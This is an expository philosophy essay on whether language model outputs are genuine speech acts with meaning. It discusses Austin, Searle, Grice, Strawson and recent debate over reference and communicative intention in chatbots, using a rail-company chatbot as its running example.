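# Communicative intent and whether language model outputs are genuine speech acts

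## Speech acts, speaker meaning and how chatbots produce text

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, promising, asking, warning or apologising. Philosophers have studied speech acts closely since the mid-twentieth century, and for most of that time they could assume the speaker was human. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce sentences that look just like assertions and promises, and philosophers disagree about whether these are genuine speech acts.

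Suppose a traveller asks a rail company's chatbot how late she can get home tonight, and it replies, "The last train leaves at 23:40. I'll hold a seat for you." The first sentence looks like an assertion and the second like a promise. If a clerk at the ticket window had said the same words, he would clearly have asserted when the train leaves and promised to hold a seat, and the traveller could complain if the time was wrong or he didn't hold the seat. But it takes an argument to show that the chatbot asserted or promised anything.

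### What a speaker does with words

Much of the vocabulary for that argument comes from *How to Do Things with Words*, the published version of lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin distinguished three acts within a single utterance. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as ordering or warning. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as alarming someone. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!", using "shoot" to mean shoot and "her" to refer to a particular woman. In saying this he urges or orders the hearer to shoot her, and by saying it he may persuade the hearer to do so.

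The locutionary act has several layers. A monkey that makes a noise like "go" has not uttered the word "go". A person can also utter words in grammatical order without using them to mean or refer to anything, for example by reading out a Latin sentence without understanding it. A sceptic about chatbots will compare them to the reader of Latin, because they produce words in grammatical order but nothing in the machine refers to, say, a train.

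The illocutionary act adds force, which makes an utterance a warning or a promise and is distinct from what the utterance says. Someone can know exactly what "It is going to charge" means, and which animal it is about, without knowing whether the speaker is giving a warning or making a remark. *Speech Acts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "I'll hold a seat for you" may be a strict promise or only announce a vague intention, and Austin thought the difference between the two mattered greatly.

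If the traveller believes the reply, orders another drink and sets out at 23:20, the chatbot's output has changed what she believes and does, whichever theory of speech acts is right. That doesn't show that anyone asserted anything, since such effects can come about without words. Austin observed that one can intimidate a person by waving a stick. A rough test separates the act performed in speaking, which Austin called the illocutionary act, from its effects on the hearer. A speaker can say "I warn you that", but not "I convince you that". The commitment a promise creates is part of the act, like the warning, because being bound is part of having promised rather than a further effect of it. Austin did tie the illocutionary act to one effect on the audience, which he called uptake. The hearer has to grasp the meaning and force of the words, so someone who shouts a warning that no one hears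 has only tried to warn.

Meaningful words can also occur without an illocutionary act. A sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" has not promised anything, and someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone in a windowless room has not made an assertion, even if it is raining. In *Chatting with Bots*, a paper on whether chatbots can assert, Williams and Bayne (2024) add the case of ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form a sentence about the capital of Chad. So a well-formed English sentence on the traveller's screen does not establish that she has received an assertion.

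But the chatbot does much more than the ants. If the traveller types "Are you sure?", it may give the source of the time or correct itself. Williams and Bayne point out that people expect an asserter to defend a claim, explain it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if it proves unsupported. They add that advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech act, informing in one line and asking or joking in the next. Williams and Bayne treat this as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, but not as proof of it, which seems about right.

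### Searle's five classes

Assertions and promises are two kinds of illocutionary act among many. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the American philosopher John Searle sorted these acts into five classes, mainly by their point, or what each kind of act is for. He also used direction of fit, which is whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to be made to match the words. He illustrated this with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But if the detective has written "bacon" and the man took pork chops, the detective can correct the mistake by changing his list. The shopper can't, because his list was meant to guide what he put in the cart.

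The last ingredient is the mental state that a speaker expresses in performing the act. The table uses "assertives", Searle's later name for the class he called "representatives" in 1975.

| Class | Point | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example from the rail chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Commit the speaker to something's being so | Words to world | Belief | "The last train leaves at 23:40." |
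| Directives | Try to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Wish | "Please enter your booking number." |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to a future action | World to words | Intention | "I'll hold a seat for you." |
| Expressives | Express an attitude to some state of affairs | None | Varies, e.g. regret | "I'm sorry your train was late." |
| Declarations | Make something so by declaring it so | Both | None | "Your booking is now cancelled." |

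The assertion and the promise in the rail reply go wrong in different ways. If the train actually leaves at 23:10, the assertion is false and someone should correct it. If there is no seat, somebody has failed to do what was promised, and rewriting the sentence will not help the traveller. The promise, unlike the assertion, therefore raises the question of whose conduct is supposed to match the words. A program can perhaps hold a seat if the company has connected it to the booking system, but not if it only outputs text.

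On Searle's account, a speaker can perform a speech act without having the mental state it expresses. A liar still makes a statement when he expresses a belief he doesn't have, and people make promises they don't intend to keep. The account therefore doesn't support the argument that a chatbot can't assert or promise simply because it has no beliefs or intentions. In Williams and Bayne's reconstruction, the argument instead requires that an asserter at least have the capacity to believe or disbelieve what it utters. Liars have that capacity, and whether chatbots have it is a large part of the dispute.

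Declarations depend less on the speaker's state of mind. Searle argued that to appoint a chairman or declare a war, a speaker must not only know the language but also hold the right position in an institution. Whether "Your booking is now cancelled" cancels the booking seems to depend mostly on what powers the company has given the system, and little on what happens inside the model.

### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

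In *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of the word "mean". In the first, which he called natural meaning, a patient's spots mean measles, and one cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". In the second, which he called nonnatural meaning, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and one can add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Nonnatural meaning also involves a person, since the conductor meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

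"The last train leaves at 23:40" has nonnatural meaning by this test, since the sentence means the same when the time is wrong. But the traveller can also treat the reply as evidence, as she would treat smoke as evidence of fire. If she has found that the chatbot's times are nearly always right, "23:40" on her screen is good evidence of a train at 23:40, whether or not anyone meant anything by it. So people can learn a great deal from chatbots even if it is unsettled whether chatbots tell them things.

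Nonnatural meaning comes in two varieties. Sentence meaning is what a sentence means in a language, whoever produces it. Speaker meaning is what someone means by producing it on a particular occasion, and the two often differ. If a host tells a lingering guest at 23:15 that the last train leaves at 23:40, the host means that the guest should leave. The rail chatbot's sentence has the same sentence meaning but carries no such hint. Grice took speaker meaning to be more basic, and he explained it in terms of the speaker's intention to affect an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention.

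Two examples complicate the seemingly simple argument that a chatbot has no intentions and therefore no speaker meaning. Grice was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop. He found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by the change, yet he thought that somebody's intentions were involved in some way. In the other example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a station employee reads "The next London train departs at 4 pm" over a loudspeaker because the job requires it, and does not care whether any passenger believes it. It would be odd to deny that the employee communicates the time of the train. Some of Grice's followers reply that such an utterance has meaning only in an extended sense, derived from what speakers usually mean by those words. Critics doubt that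 this reply covers all the awkward cases.

The rail chatbot resembles the traffic light and the announcer, except that nobody at the rail company wrote its reply. An official decided in advance what a red light would mean, and someone prepared the list that the announcer reads.

### How the reply comes about

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the procedure that produces such text. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in passages from an enormous collection of text. Its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random at the start, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Training then adjusts the parameters a little at a time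 to narrow the gap between the predicted token and the actual one, and after billions of steps the model can continue almost any text fluently. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people rank alternative replies, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

When the traveller types her question, the model's parameters no longer change. The model receives a single long text containing instructions from the operator (here the rail company), which might tell it to be brief and friendly, any timetable data that the company's software has added, and the conversation so far. From this text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process until the reply is complete.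 After "The last train leaves at 23:", the token "40" might have a probability of 0.98, with "10" having most of the remaining probability. The same question can therefore produce different wording on different evenings and, if an unlikely token is drawn, a different departure time.

We can't tell from an accurate account of a system's low-level operations whether those operations, suitably organised, amount to believing or intending something. Hammers striking strings can produce harmony, and firing neurons can produce thought. Yet many people feel that because a chatbot draws tokens from a probability distribution, it obviously can't mean or assert anything. Millière and Buckner call this pattern of inference the Redescription Fallacy, and they want evidence about what trained models do and how they do it. Their point removes one argument against chatbot speech acts but doesn't provide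 one in favour.

### Four questions about one reply

There are, then, at least four separate things to ask about "The last train leaves at 23:40. I'll hold a seat for you."

1. Does the string of words mean anything?
2. Does the model mean anything by it?
3. Does anyone perform a speech act in producing it?
4. Who answers for it if the train has gone or the seat is taken?

The current debate divides along similar lines. In the essay collection *Communicating with AI* (Oxford University Press, 2026), philosophers disagree about literal meaning, about beliefs and intentions, and about responsibility and trust. A position on one of these issues does not determine one's position on the others.

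One could hold, for instance, that the words have their ordinary English meaning, that the model means nothing by them, and that the company still makes an assertion through the chatbot, as it might through a departure board. The company would then be responsible for the time stated. Williams and Bayne discuss a comparable case from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour and the request she makes there is his. Nickel also allowed that nobody may be responsible for what a machine produces.

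A stricter critic would stop at the first question. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye call their chapter in the Oxford volume "The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless". If they are right, and if it follows that nobody asserted anything about the train, the traveller is still stranded at midnight. The company may still owe her a taxi, just as it might if she had relied on a slow station clock, which doesn't assert anything either.

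The answers can differ between the two sentences of the reply. The first is backed by a timetable that a company takes responsibility for. The second contains the word "I". If "I" refers to the model, the promise would bind something that may have no way of keeping it and nothing to lose by breaking it. If it refers to the company, the promise would bind a firm in which no person decided to make it. One could consistently count the first sentence as an assertion and deny that the second is a promise.

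How far the questions are independent depends on one's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises speech acts as acts that one can perform by speaker-meaning that one is doing so, which makes it hard to see how a model that means nothing could perform one in its own right. Acts that belong to fixed conventions seem different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a poker player who says "check" at the right moment has checked, even if he intended to bet. If Grice was right that the meaning of words ultimately depends on what people mean by them, doubt about the model's intentions may also affect the first question, because it is unclear whether words that no person chose keep their meaning.

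## Whether the words mean anything without a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words nobody chose do not keep their meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, along with certain beliefs about what the words mean.
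2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.

It follows that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, which is a stronger claim than that the model means nothing by them. If the rail chatbot writes "The last train leaves at 23:40" and the train leaves at 23:10, the sentence would not be false, because it would have no meaning.

### Bats, glasses and boots

Much of the support for the first premise comes from cases in which one string of words could be used to say several things. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She might be talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her intention settles which. To test this, they suppose that she says it after mistaking a cricket bat in the window for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, and on this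 interpretation she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she was talking about an animal. They haven't run a survey, but the judgement seems right.

Pronouns raise the same problem. On reading "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will picture Maya in Maya's glasses. But if they know Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, they will probably picture Sita in her own. Maya could also be wearing Sita's glasses, or Sita could be wearing Maya's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model without intentions produced these sentences, nothing would settle which of these it had said, so it would have said nothing. Words like "tall" are similar, since a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall is tall for his age but short for a human being. The same is true of "the last train",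 which could be the last one tonight or the last before the line closes for good.

In discussing "tall", they make an exception for outputs that rely on the user's prompt. This exception matters a lot for chatbots, because nearly everything a chatbot writes follows a prompt. If the traveller's question about tonight can fill in what the reply leaves open, many outputs have a definite content after all.

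A word can have several possible meanings without being meaningless. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers a model whose training texts use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the Greek shipping magnate. He suggests that the name in the model's output may be ambiguous, as competent speakers' words sometimes are.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to close this gap with a more general argument. Marks on a screen get their meaning only from conventions, which are arbitrary, and the same marks could mean something different in infinitely many possible languages. So something has to determine which conventions govern a particular use. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she is talking about a car's storage space in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and her intention determines which variety she is speaking. Her intention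 isn't enough by itself, because she can't say this to Canadians in Toronto and mean the car when she has no reason to think they could work that out. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that some such intention is necessary for every word, ambiguous or not.

The argument depends heavily on this step, which is open to doubt. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on the philosopher Emma Borg to distinguish setting up a convention from following one. Perhaps a word has meaning only if someone once meant something by it, but it doesn't follow that each later use needs its own intention.

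The premise may also seem to ask too much of people, since nobody resolves to speak British English before each sentence and a small child has no concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which show in behaviour and which a person may be unable to put into words. On their account, Sita understands both meanings of "bat" because she has two concepts, one for each. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that connection is her intention to talk about the animal. A child can meet this standard. The standard also makes the question about models partly empirical, because the answer depends on whether something inside a model differs between the two uses of "bat" and helps to explain what the model writes.

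### What a model encodes

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the words mean nothing without a speaker's intention. Software splits text into tokens based on which strings of characters are frequent, not on units of meaning, and each token has an identification number. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the word refers to the mammal or the sports equipment. If so, nothing in the vector could make the output about one rather than the other.

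This is true of the first step in the process but not of the later ones. As Grindrod explains, older systems such as Word2vec (2013) did give each word a single vector, so that "bank" had the same one in texts about rivers and texts about money. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, also start from a fixed vector for each token. They then recompute it from the surrounding text. In simplified form:

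new vector for "bat" = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v comes from the vector of one word in the text, and each a is a weight for how much that word contributes. The network computes the weights by comparing the vectors with one another, then scales the weights to add up to 1. The result for "bat" will be different if the earlier words include "cave" and "wings" than if they include "cricket" and "innings". The network repeats this procedure in each layer. The token number for "bat" never changes, but its vectors in the later layers depend on the words that came before it.

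Researchers have studied what these later vectors contain by training a second network, called a probe, to detect some linguistic property from the vectors alone. Grindrod cites Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), who used probes on Google's language model BERT and found information about parts of speech, sentence structure, the roles things play in an event, and which expressions refer to the same thing. A reader needs the last of these to work out who "she" is in the sentence about the red glasses. Grindrod also notes that the best systems for telling word senses apart rely on vectors of this general kind.

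So the claim that a model encodes "bat" identically in every use is wrong as stated, but this doesn't refute the second premise. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it when writing. And a vector that separates two uses of "bat" might still not be about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that engineers can train a transformer on protein sequences or brain scans, and they argue that nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would have exactly the same parameters as one trained on English. The model's internals alone therefore can't determine what its words refer to.

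This last point seems correct. But many philosophers think it is true of people as well.

### Borrowing a reference

According to semantic externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the mind of the person using it. Hilary Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had matching beliefs about what they called "water". Yet their words referred to different liquids, because each word's history involved a different liquid. An externalist can likewise say that the words of the English and English* models refer to different things, even though the models match internally, because their training texts have different histories.

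Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to names. In their example, Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

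Suppose a model trains on the same sentence and then produces it. Like Luke, the model has never met Peano and knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the name in its output refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They think its ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of membership, but they leave the question open. Their claim covers only the model's words, and they do not try to settle whether the model itself refers to anyone.

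Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the example but deny that picking up a word from a community is enough. They rely on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who described how a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to its bearer. Kripke imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to his pet aardvark. He would have learned the name from people who use it for the emperor, but he would be using it for the aardvark. Kripke thought that to borrow a reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. If models can't have this deferential intention, they can't borrow a word's reference from the community. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention may be minimal, perhaps no more than an implicit aim to go along with the community's usage. They leave open whether models have such an aim.

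Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and tries to do without the intention altogether. In the aardvark case, the intention rules out a speaker who departs from the old use. When someone first learns a name, something has to ensure that they will go on using it as others do. After that, Koch argues, they don't need a new intention each time, as long as they don't form the intention to use the name differently. The original intention ensures this continuity in people, while a model's design ensures it because engineers build the model to use words as its training texts do, and a model without mental states doesn't decide to use a name differently.

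This seems a good answer to Kripke's case. If the requirement exists to secure continuity, it shouldn't matter much what secures it. But continuity alone doesn't determine which established use is meant. A model trained on ordinary English continues both uses of "bat" and the use of "Muhammad" for millions of different men.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the problem about "Muhammad" against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend a purer externalism in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, a name refers to whatever is the main causal source of the information that the system associates with it, and no intentions are needed. If the main source for "Muhammad" is the boxer, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could perhaps reply that the relevant information varies with context, as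 the vectors do. It is harder to answer the objection that most effects do not represent their causes, just as the spots caused by measles are not a name for measles.

One could also deny that meaning always involves a link to the world. On some theories, "and" means what it does because of its role in reasoning. Someone who accepts "A and B" accepts both parts, and vice versa. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) use a theory of this kind to defend the meaningfulness of some model outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already mean something, so this defence needs a separate explanation of how they get their meaning.

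### Public language, design and grammar

Grindrod thinks philosophers often start this debate with the wrong question, which is whether a model's internal states are about the world, as beliefs are. He doubts that pre-training alone produces such states, but he denies that the outputs are meaningless without them. People who use a language rely on its existing system of meanings, and perhaps models can too.

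He develops this in two ways. One draws on Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Producers of the practice deal with the bearer directly and can add what they find out. Consumers only use the information already in circulation. Everyone alive is a consumer of "Aristotle", yet we still refer to him. Models would be consumers of every name they use. This partly supports the sceptic, since models would then depend entirely on people who have dealt with the things named.

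Evans still required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular practice of using a name, mainly because several people or places can share the same name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might determine which one the name refers to. If a chatbot mentions Newport and then lists trains from Cardiff, the name presumably refers to the Newport in Wales.

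Grindrod's other model is Ruth Millikan's theory, in which words and grammatical forms survive because people keep reproducing them for what they do. Declarative sentences produce beliefs in hearers, and speakers and hearers both benefit often enough to keep the form going. A new instance has its meaning because of this history, whatever its producer has in mind. An ant that traces a sentence in the sand isn't part of the history, because the match is a coincidence. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before, since it picks up too little of why people use words as they do. He thinks large language models pick up enough, though it is hard to say where the line falls. He also admits that words like "that" remain a problem, because theories that don't appeal to intentions often explain them by gestures or by what people can see, and language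 models have little access to either.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that ChatGPT's words have a derived reference because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. He imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When an automatic "Message for SAMUEL" arrives from their bank, the name refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank had either in mind. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true temperature because people designed it to. On Wheeler's view, the words of an identical system that came together by accident, without training on human writing, would have no derived reference.

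Wheeler rejects Koch's chain because he thinks training uses texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. He relies partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works, which are weak evidence. Either way, both rely on design to connect the outputs with human language. A general intention that the system should give true answers also doesn't determine the details. The bank's computer gets the right Samuel from a form he filled in, and a rail chatbot may get the right train from a timetable. A chatbot in a free-ranging conversation may have nothing comparable to consult.

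Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare language models to photocopiers, whose copies have meaning even though the machines intend nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the photocopier leaves her text unaltered. Their reply seems fair when a model composes new sentences, but not when it repeats a passage word for word.

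Green offers a simpler argument than any of these, and it covers "and" and "not" as well as names. Austin used the term phatic act for uttering words as words of a language, whether or not the speaker understands them. His reader of Latin performs one, and the words keep their Latin meanings. Green's own example is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. He could utter it knowing which word is the noun and which the verb, but not knowing that it is about dogs. Dust that settled into the same letters would contain no words, because grammar played no part in forming them. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have the usual meanings. On this view, the comparison with the reader of Latin counts against the sceptic's claim that the outputs are meaningless.

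Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that Austin required the speaker to utter the words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, which Koch takes to involve an intention. A person whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go". Koch also objects that sensitivity to grammar can't connect a name with its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, he has not referred to them.

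The example of the made-up name shows that Green needs some link between a word and its established use, and Koch's chain could supply one. The objection about intention is less convincing. An intention distinguishes saying "go" from accidentally making the same noise, but a model's output doesn't match English by accident. Koch argues that design can replace the intention to borrow a name, and it is not clear why design couldn't also replace the intention to speak English.

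### Ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn so much from them. Suppose Sita comes across an ant's trail that spells "A bat is stuck in the window". She will probably think of an animal or a piece of equipment straight away, even if she knows that an ant made the trail. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. If pressed, she would agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she gives it "ersatz meaning" and think readers give chatbot outputs meaning in the same way.

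The pretence can be very useful. In one of their examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But the answer is relevant only if it is about the animal, and it would be obviously false if it were about sports equipment, so the reader chooses the animal meaning and learns something true. On this view, she does not learn it by testimony, because nobody has told her anything. They leave open how she does come to know it.

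The traveller can likewise read the rail chatbot's reply as about tonight's train, and catch it. But the view has an odd consequence, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept in the case of the bat. Someone who took the reply to be about sports equipment would have chosen an uninformative reading, but strictly speaking she would not have misunderstood the reply, because there was nothing to misunderstand.

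## How communicative intentions work in Grice's theory

A chatbot that produces the sentence "The last train leaves at 23:40" may not mean anything by it, even if the words keep their ordinary English meaning. Whether the chatbot means something depends on what speaker meaning requires, and most of the debate starts from Grice's 1957 answer.

### Three intentions

Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, split the intention that Grice described into three parts. A speaker means something by an utterance if he intends:

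1. to produce a certain response in an audience, such as a belief;
2. the audience to recognise that he intends this;
3. the audience's recognition to be at least part of their reason for the response.

Suppose a clerk at a ticket window tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40. He wants her to believe it, he wants her to see that he wants this, and he expects her to believe it partly because she sees that. His intention can give her a reason to believe it because she assumes he wouldn't want her to unless he knew it was true.

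The first intention separates meaning something from merely causing a belief. Grice was arguing against the theory that meaning is roughly a tendency to cause beliefs. He pointed out that men tend to put on tail coats before going to a dance, and that people who see a man putting one on conclude that he is going to a dance. But the man doesn't mean that he is going to a dance by putting on the coat.

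The second intention rules out secret manipulation. A man might leave someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene to make the detective believe that its owner is the murderer. He hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention.

The third condition is meant to separate telling from openly showing. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and he presumably intends her to recognise that intention. But the head would convince her whatever she thought Herod was trying to do, so Grice denied that Herod meant, in his sense, that John was dead. He made the same point by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make her husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would have this effect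 only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to inform him, and not just doodling.

The audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must also give them a reason to respond as intended, rather than just cause the response. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a particular grunt is intended to make him blush. Grice didn't think the grunt meant anything, because the recognition causes the blush without giving the person any choice about it.

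The third intention may exclude too much. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, describes losing a friend in a crowd and calling out "I am here". His voice would show her where he is even if he were talking to someone else, and he intends her to use it that way. Yet he is surely communicating with her. Recanati concluded that Herod communicates too, which seems right. People can communicate by showing something as well as by telling it, though the two are different.

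A speaker doesn't need to rehearse a plan to have communicative intentions. Grice thought that explicit intentions about language were comparatively rare. We normally presume that people intend to convey what their words usually convey, and we use context to settle doubtful cases. If a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, we assume he doesn't want a bicycle pump. So the fact that a chatbot never formulates an intention before it answers doesn't rule out its having communicative intentions. But while the presumption helps us decide what a speaker intends, it is much weaker evidence that something has intentions at all.

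### Strawson's counterexample

Strawson described, in abstract terms, a case that meets all three conditions although nobody in it is trying to communicate. Suppose, for example, that Ben wants Ann to believe that the last train isn't running. He switches off the platform lights and hangs a chain across the entrance while Ann watches from a café. He knows she is watching, but she doesn't know that he knows, and he wants to keep it that way. Ann can see that he is staging the scene, so she doesn't treat the dark platform as evidence about the train, but she realises that he wants her to believe it isn't running. Since she thinks he wouldn't want this unless it were true, she believes it, as he planned.

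Ben has all three intentions, but he hasn't told Ann anything or tried to. She thinks he is trying to give her a certain impression, not that he is letting her know something. Strawson therefore added a fourth intention, that the audience recognise the second. Ben lacks it, because he doesn't want Ann to realise that he meant her to see through the scene.

Four intentions may not be enough either. A more devious schemer might hide the fourth, which would call for a fifth, and so on. Strawson didn't think this regress was necessarily objectionable, but he doubted that anyone could be sure of completing the list. He wanted to capture the idea that a communicator's intention is "wholly overt".

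Grice later proposed banning hidden intentions instead of adding more open ones. In Recanati's version, the speaker doesn't need any of the endless further intentions, as long as he has no intention that conflicts with them. Ben fails this test because he is hiding something from Ann. A simple machine that can't hide its intentions would easily satisfy the ban, but it would still need the open intentions.

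The philosopher Stephen Schiffer doubted that any ban of this kind would work. His own solution, published in 1972, relied on mutual knowledge. Two people mutually know something if they both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. On his account, a communicator must intend his intentions to be mutually known. People can have mutual knowledge without working through these steps one by one. If a clerk and a traveller are looking at each other across a counter, for example, each can see that the other sees this. Ben and Ann don't mutually know even that she is watching, because she doesn't know that he knows.

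In *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), Bach and Harnish use a reflexive intention, one the speaker intends the audience to recognise as intended to be recognised. They add that a communicative intention is fulfilled just by being recognised. Once the traveller recognises what the clerk is trying to tell her, he has told her, but she may recognise that he is trying to convince her and remain unconvinced.

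The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that an intention that refers to itself would be infinitely long if spelled out, and that nobody could have such an intention in mind. Recanati answered with an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which a man wants his lover to know everything about him, including this wish. We can understand his wish without listing everything it covers, even though it refers to itself. But Recanati couldn't find an equally simple description of the intentions involved in communication, and he preferred the ban on hidden intentions. The ban also seems the best choice here, because it requires less of a speaker's mind and still excludes Ben.

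### Informing and communicating

Grice's first intention, to make the audience believe something, also faces an objection, because people often state things without having that intention. Examples include a station announcer and someone who answers a question for the record.

Bach and Harnish deal with this by separating understanding from believing. On their account, a speaker who makes a statement intends the hearer to take it as a reason, though not necessarily a sufficient one, to think that he believes what he says and that he intends her to believe it too. The statement succeeds as communication if she recognises this intention, even if she thinks he is lying. If she also believes him, that is a further effect.

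In *Relevance* (1986), Sperber and Wilson draw a related distinction between informative and communicative intentions. A speaker's informative intention is to make something manifest to the audience, that is, to enable them to perceive or infer it. His communicative intention is to make it mutually manifest, to him and to them, that he has this informative intention. If the clerk leaves a timetable open where the traveller will see it and pretends to be tidying the counter, he has only an informative intention, but if he catches her eye and slides the timetable towards her, he has both.

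One of the two intentions can also succeed when the other fails. If the traveller understands that the clerk wants to inform her that the train leaves at 23:40, but she trusts her phone, which shows 23:10, the clerk has communicated with her without informing her. Herod has both intentions, so on this view he communicates, as Recanati thought.

### Speaking to nobody

A clerk who keeps talking because he hasn't noticed the traveller walk away still means what he says, since he thinks he has an audience. It is harder to explain what he means when he writes "last train 23:40" in a private notebook or mutters it to himself. Treating his future self as the audience explains only some cases of this kind. Someone who works through a problem aloud already has the information and may not care whether he remembers the words.

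In 1969 Grice suggested that a speaker with no audience intends his utterance to be one that would produce a particular response in a certain kind of person, if there were one. This would let a clerk's notebook entry have speaker meaning, but it requires the clerk to have thought about imaginary readers, which he may never have done.

Other theories avoid the problem by holding that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, whether or not the speaker wants to affect anyone. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), concedes that on some theories of this kind a chatbot might be able to assert things even if it can't think about anyone's beliefs. So if cases of solitary speech show that speaker meaning never requires an intention about an audience, many of the requirements discussed below are too strict for chatbots as well.

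### A ladder of four demands

Grice's analysis combines several abilities that a system could have separately. We can arrange them as a ladder on which each step includes the one before:

1. The speaker has goals.
2. The speaker has goals about an audience.
3. The speaker has goals about what the audience believes.
4. The speaker intends the audience to recognise such a goal.

Grice's own examples involve different levels of intention. A policeman who stops a car by standing in its way wants the driver to stop, but he needn't care what the driver thinks. The man with the handkerchief wants to influence what the detective believes, but he hides this aim. The person who makes the drawing wants the husband to recognise what he is trying to do, and a policeman who stops a car by waving wants the same recognition from the driver.

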